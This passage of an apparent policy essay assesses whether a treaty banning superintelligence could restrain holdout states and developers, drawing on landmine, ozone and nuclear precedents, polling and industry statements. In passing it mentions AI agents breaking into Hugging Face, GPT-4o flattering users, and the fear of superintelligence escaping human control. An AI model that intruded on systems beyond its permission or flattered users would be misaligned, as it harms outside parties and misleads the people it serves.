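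MIRI and the middle-power plan propose much the same final treaty, and the middle-power plan would even use MIRI's verification rules, but they differ on how to get there. MIRI expects most countries to follow once the United States and China agree, whereas the middle-power plan relies on other countries to pressure those two. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, which is a fair reason to consider other routes. MIRI's route is still much more likely to be enforceable. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft also allows sanctions and, as a last resort, narrow cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence. Such threats are dangerous whoever makes them, but they are more believable from the two strongest military powers than from a coalition those powers oppose.

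Starting without the leaders also makes it harder to keep members. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a treaty between NATO members and China. One likely reason for a country to leave is that an outsider could realistically build more advanced AI than the members have. Finke recommends requiring four months' notice of withdrawal, about as long as the fastest-built frontier data centre took to construct. In a coalition of middle powers, outsiders would be ahead from the first day. Members could not later claim to be surprised by this, but their opposition parties and armies would raise it constantly.

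Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that middle powers should work with the United States instead. It says the United States needs countries such as Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands to beat China, so they should help it and use its dependence on them to protect their own interests. This plan is far more realistic than an embargo on a military ally, and it uses the same control over chips. But it would help one side develop AI faster, which the treaty against superintelligence is meant to prevent. It also requires the United States to keep its promises after it no longer needs the help.

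Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) sees some merit in aligning with a superpower, since the next big advance in AI hacking is unlikely to come from anywhere else, but argues that only coordination would give middle powers real influence. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) warns that dependence would expose middle powers' economies and political systems to decisions made abroad, but advises them not to cut valuable partnerships or try to build everything themselves. Governments could follow that advice and still coordinate on inspections or incident reports, but they could not join a treaty that banned American AI services without going against it.

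The choice also depends on how close superintelligence seems. Suppose a coalition's penalties cost the United States 3% of its GDP every year for five years, or about 15% of one year's GDP in total. If the American government thought that continuing gave it an extra 10% chance of a decisive lead over China, it would accept the penalties as long as it valued that lead at more than one and a half years' GDP:

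0.15 ÷ 0.10 = 1.5

A government that expected AI to give it a decisive lead would probably value it at far more than that. The treaty's supporters concede that even complete economic isolation might not stop a superpower that thinks superintelligence is near, so they want to start early and keep force as a last resort. But the calculation leaves out the chance that the winner would lose control of the AI it built. If American or Chinese leaders came to take that danger seriously, they would have a reason to stop even without the coalition's penalties.

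## Whether the conditions that restrained holdouts exist for frontier AI

Some countries and companies have refused to join an agreement but changed their behaviour anyway. The table compares six treaties to show under what conditions this happened. The United States backed the ozone treaty, so the holdouts in that column are countries that joined late.

| | Landmines | Cluster munitions | Nuclear weapons | International Criminal Court | Ozone | Kyoto |
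|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much holdouts valued the activity | Little for the US outside Korea; a lot for Russia | Little for most manufacturers; more for armies | Very highly | Very highly: keeping their own people out of foreign courts | Moderately | Highly: cheap energy |
| Substitutes | For most uses | For most uses | None, in the holdouts' view | Trials at home | Yes, and soon cheap | Few at the time |
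| Visible breaches | Yes | Yes | Arsenals are known, but nobody uses them | Crimes often are, but cases take years | Trade was easy to see | Yes, in national figures |
| Dependence on members' markets | Only for mine exports | Some manufacturers | No | No; the court depended on American banks and software | Yes | Yes, but the treaty did not use it |
| Whether holdouts undid members' restraint | Russia's threat drove five members out | Lithuania left | Hardly, since members had no weapons | Not directly | Trade limits prevented it | Yes, through leakage |
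| What changed | American restraint, later reversed; exports collapsed | Several companies stopped | No significant limit | Some leaders' travel | Everyone joined | Little in the US |
| Backlash | Little | Lobbying of allies | Boycott and pressure on allies | Aid cuts and sanctions | Little | None; the US just left |

No holdout in these cases gave up something it considered vital. Textron dropped a weapon that was hard to sell, and Putin stayed away from a few summits. Visibility helped campaigners direct disapproval at a particular army or manufacturer, but it was not enough on its own. Everyone knows which states have nuclear weapons, yet those states keep them.

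The disapproval also had to come from people the holdout needed. *Follow-up initiatives and challenges*, a chapter of a European course on arms control, concludes that stigma restrained the United States more than other military powers. It argues that the cluster munitions ban still has some force because American officials took more than a year to approve transfers to Ukraine and had to justify them publicly as an exception. That is a fair point, although the ban did not prevent the transfers.

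Holdouts were therefore most likely to hold back when:

1. Stopping cost them little, usually because they had a substitute.
2. Outsiders could see what they were doing.
3. Customers, investors, allies or voters they depended on objected.
4. Their conduct did not frighten members into giving up their own restraint.
5. The pressure had years to build.

Six cases are too few to show how much each condition matters, especially because several conditions usually occurred together. The ozone treaty also shows that trade pressure can partly substitute for stigma.

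### What developers and governments would give up

Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in a single year, mostly on AI data centres, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (March 2026). The nine nuclear-armed states spent $119 billion on their nuclear weapons in 2025, less than a fifth as much. Most of the data centres will serve customers rather than train frontier models, but companies do not invest this much in something they could easily give up.

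The American government also sees a lot at stake. President Trump opposes slowing AI down because he expects that doing so would give China an advantage, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours on 12 September 2026, the four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace of development. Landmine manufacturers never asked for anything similar. A closer comparison is DuPont, which wanted limits on CFCs as long as its foreign competitors faced them too. A developer that slows down alone loses customers and researchers to its rivals, but if all of them slow down together, each keeps roughly its place.

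Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up "relatively little strategic advantage", according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman supports "pacing" but says it doesn't mean stopping and progress will remain rapid. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposes a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

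Unlike the nuclear-armed states, several leading developers say they would accept a moderate slowdown that also applied to their rivals. But they have no substitute for being ahead, and an agreement among countries other than the United States and China could not guarantee an American developer that its rivals in those two countries would slow down too.

### What outsiders can see of a training run

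A large AI data centre is hard to hide. Satellites can photograph the building and its cooling equipment, and planning documents and power contracts often reveal its size. Researchers can use this information to estimate how many chips it holds, but they can't tell from a photograph whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each able to do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training uses 40% of that capacity:

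100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 250,000 seconds, or about three days

Training at this data centre could therefore cross the EU's threshold for its strictest duties in about three days, and the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, which is a tenth as high, in about seven hours. Training keeps nearly all the chips busy at once, which might show in the electricity readings, but only the owner and the power company see those.

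Models that a company uses only internally are even harder to observe. Outsiders mostly learn about them from what the company publishes, staff who speak out, or accidents that affect someone outside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's own systems, the public might have heard much less about the incident. California's 2025 law requires large developers to send summaries of their risk assessments for internal models to the state, which keeps them confidential.

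The best view of frontier AI developers now comes from evaluators who work inside the companies. Amodei proposed giving them "ongoing, employee-like access", including offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic announced in October that six staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had such access, and OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in November. Both companies can redact some of what the evaluators publish.

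A holdout could keep evaluators out. Nobody can watch a training run without help from the developer, its staff or its government, whereas landmine campaigners could photograph a minefield or count the wounded in a hospital without an army's permission.

### Public opinion and the campaigns against superintelligence

Americans are worried about advanced AI, and their answers depend heavily on the alternatives in the question:

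| Survey | Question or choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025, 2,000 adults | Whether to develop superhuman AI | 64%: not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never; 5%: as quickly as possible |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | A temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, or no regulation | Ban 63%, no regulation 17% |
| The same survey | The same ban, or mandatory safety standards | Ban 21%, standards 66% |
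| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | What AI companies should do about the pace of development | 30%: stop building powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated; 47%: slow down |
| AP-NORC, published October 2026 | The speed of AI development | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |

The Future of Life Institute, which published *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), campaigns for a ban. But Quinnipiac and AP-NORC, which don't, also found most people uneasy about the pace of AI development. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports another survey, in which more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

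In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), support for a ban fell from 63% to 21% when respondents could choose mandatory standards instead. Many apparently wanted some form of control and chose the ban when it was the only option. International coordination was among the less popular ideas in the survey. Voters supported coordinating with allies on standards by 55% to 26%, while 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems.

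Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of respondents would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, nearly three times the share that wanted to stop development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also reports in its headline that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

The main campaign for a prohibition began on 22 October 2025 with a statement from the Future of Life Institute. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until most scientists agree that the work will be safe and under control, and the public firmly supports it. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists early signatories including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's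 national security adviser Susan Rice. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatures and described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

A month earlier, more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations had launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines during the UN General Assembly. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 to prohibit certain AI uses and behaviours, with robust enforcement. Governments have reached no such agreement, with less than a month left before the deadline.

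Neither campaign has had a measurable effect on how a developer builds AI. The labs called for a slower pace almost eleven months after the superintelligence statement, and ABC News links their calls to the more recent resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned of the threat to humanity. The campaign for a prohibition has made more progress with politicians. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new regulator had set rules. Common Dreams reported that more than two-thirds of likely voters backed the proposal in a Data for Progress poll.

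### Why a weapon is easier to stigmatise

Landmines are clearly defined objects, and an army either has them or doesn't. Hardly any voters own landmines or would miss them if they were banned. Superintelligence is a level of ability that no system has clearly reached, and researchers disagree about how to tell when one has. A computing threshold is precise enough to write into law, but computing power is only a rough guide to ability.

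More than a billion people also use AI, many of them for homework, office work or medical questions. They can keep using the products even if they distrust the companies. In the Quinnipiac survey, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. A campaign that asks people to reject the next model has to explain why it differs in kind from the ones they already use.

Particular uses of AI are much easier to stigmatise. In January 2026, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and California opened investigations. Within weeks, xAI had restricted the feature, although reporters could still get such images from it afterwards. xAI had refused two chapters of the European code, so a partial holdout did change a product under pressure. But the images had obvious victims,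 and xAI could restrict the feature without giving up its model.

### Staff, customers, investors and insurers

Staff have probably had the most influence over safety practices. Frontier developers compete for a small number of researchers, who can easily find another job. Amodei tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become more interested in that practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, approves of this but points out that recruits may name a practice just to fit in, which would mislead rivals about how much it matters.

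The resignation at Anthropic in September came shortly before the labs' public statements, and both Anthropic and OpenAI soon let outside evaluators in. This is decent evidence that one employee can speed up a decision, although the resignation was not the only cause. The hacking incidents had already alarmed people, and Amodei's detailed plan must have taken some time to write. In August, Siegler (2026) noted in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that companies had no formal agreement to slow down. The labs have since accepted outside scrutiny, but their September statements did not create such an agreement.

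Customers have pushed developers both toward restraint and against it. In March 2026 OpenAI amended its new Pentagon contract to rule out domestic surveillance of Americans, after users deleted its app and some staff objected. But when OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users complained that it restored the model for paying customers within days, despite GPT-4o's record of flattering people. Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the September pledges also worried some business customers. A start-up that builds its product on a frontier model wants the next model to be better and on time.

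Investors have less reason to object than they had with cluster munitions. A pension fund could exclude a bomb-maker without much effect on its returns, but excluding Google, Microsoft and Amazon would mean giving up a large part of the American stock market. Shareholders who did object would have trouble winning a vote at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, or at Alphabet, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin together do. OpenAI said in September that it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. The delay may show some restraint, but OpenAI could have other reasons for it and could still raise money privately.

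Insurers could be harder to ignore because they charge for risk. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from business policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet. Such exclusions could make customers more careful about where they use AI. No insurer is publicly known to have made a frontier developer delay or change a model, and a developer with billions from investors can cover many losses itself.

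### Whether an accident could save time

The landmine campaign began in 1992, and about 15 years later the number of governments using mines had fallen to two. Textron stopped making cluster bombs eight years after governments agreed to ban them. Campaigners in the International Human Rights Clinic's guide describe progress on disarmament as a series of small steps over three decades.

AI will not wait that long. The AI Policy Institute cites an estimate that the length of tasks AI can complete by itself has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and faster since 2024. Even at the slower rate, that length would have quadrupled in the 14 months it took to negotiate the landmine ban. It would have grown about eighteenfold in the 29 months between the first Ottawa meeting and the day the ban took effect:

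2^(14 ÷ 7) = 4

2^(29 ÷ 7) ≈ 18

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* observes that in four years AI went from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Berkowitz's *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026) reports that Amodei warned in September that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. He may be wrong about the date, but if he is even roughly right, disapproval that takes a decade to build would come much too late.

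One reply is that a single visible accident could achieve as much as many years of campaigning, and there is good evidence for this. Israel's bombardment of southern Lebanon in 2006 led to a cluster munitions treaty within two years. Governments adopted a convention on reporting nuclear accidents five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and the United States, the Soviet Union and China all signed it on the first day. The developers promised outside scrutiny only weeks after the AI hacking incidents of summer 2026.

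An accident tends to produce rules about that kind of accident. Chernobyl led to faster warnings of nuclear accidents, but most countries with reactors kept running them. An AI accident might also have a disputed cause, or lead a government to take over the technology rather than restrain it. And if superintelligence could escape human control for good, as some people fear, there may be no chance to learn from the first disaster.

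### Incident reports, outside tests and a halt

Amodei ranks possible international agreements by difficulty. He thinks governments could most easily ban narrow and plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Getting the United States and its adversaries to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. This order matches the treaty record, since each step would require a holdout to give up more.

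Reporting incidents causes a developer some embarrassment and takes staff time, and outside testing may delay a release by weeks. Neither requires the developer to give up its best model, so a rival that refuses gains only a small advantage. Hiding a serious incident that harms an outsider is also risky, because the victim could report it. Most of the public supports such rules, and some developers have asked for them. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has called for clear incident reporting and common requirements for independent assessment.

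Zuckerberg's actions in September show the difference between these rules and a slowdown. He rejected a coordinated slowdown, but within two weeks he signed the White House accord, which calls for companies to hire outside auditors.

However, developers may accept these rules because they demand so little. A report comes after the damage, and a tester who finds a dangerous ability may have no power to stop the model from being used. Still, reports and tests would reveal more about frontier AI, and enforcing stricter rules would require that information.

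A halt currently meets almost none of these conditions. It would take away what developers and their governments value most, outsiders could not verify it without access to the data centres, and most people prefer standards to a halt when given the choice. If one developer ignored the halt, those that obeyed would have a reason to start again. Stigma could add to the pressure for a halt, but it is very unlikely to produce one in the next few years.

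An American law would not depend on these conditions in the same way, because Congress can bind American developers that object. The Sanders and Casar bill would try to do this, but it would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. It would still leave Chinese developers free to continue.
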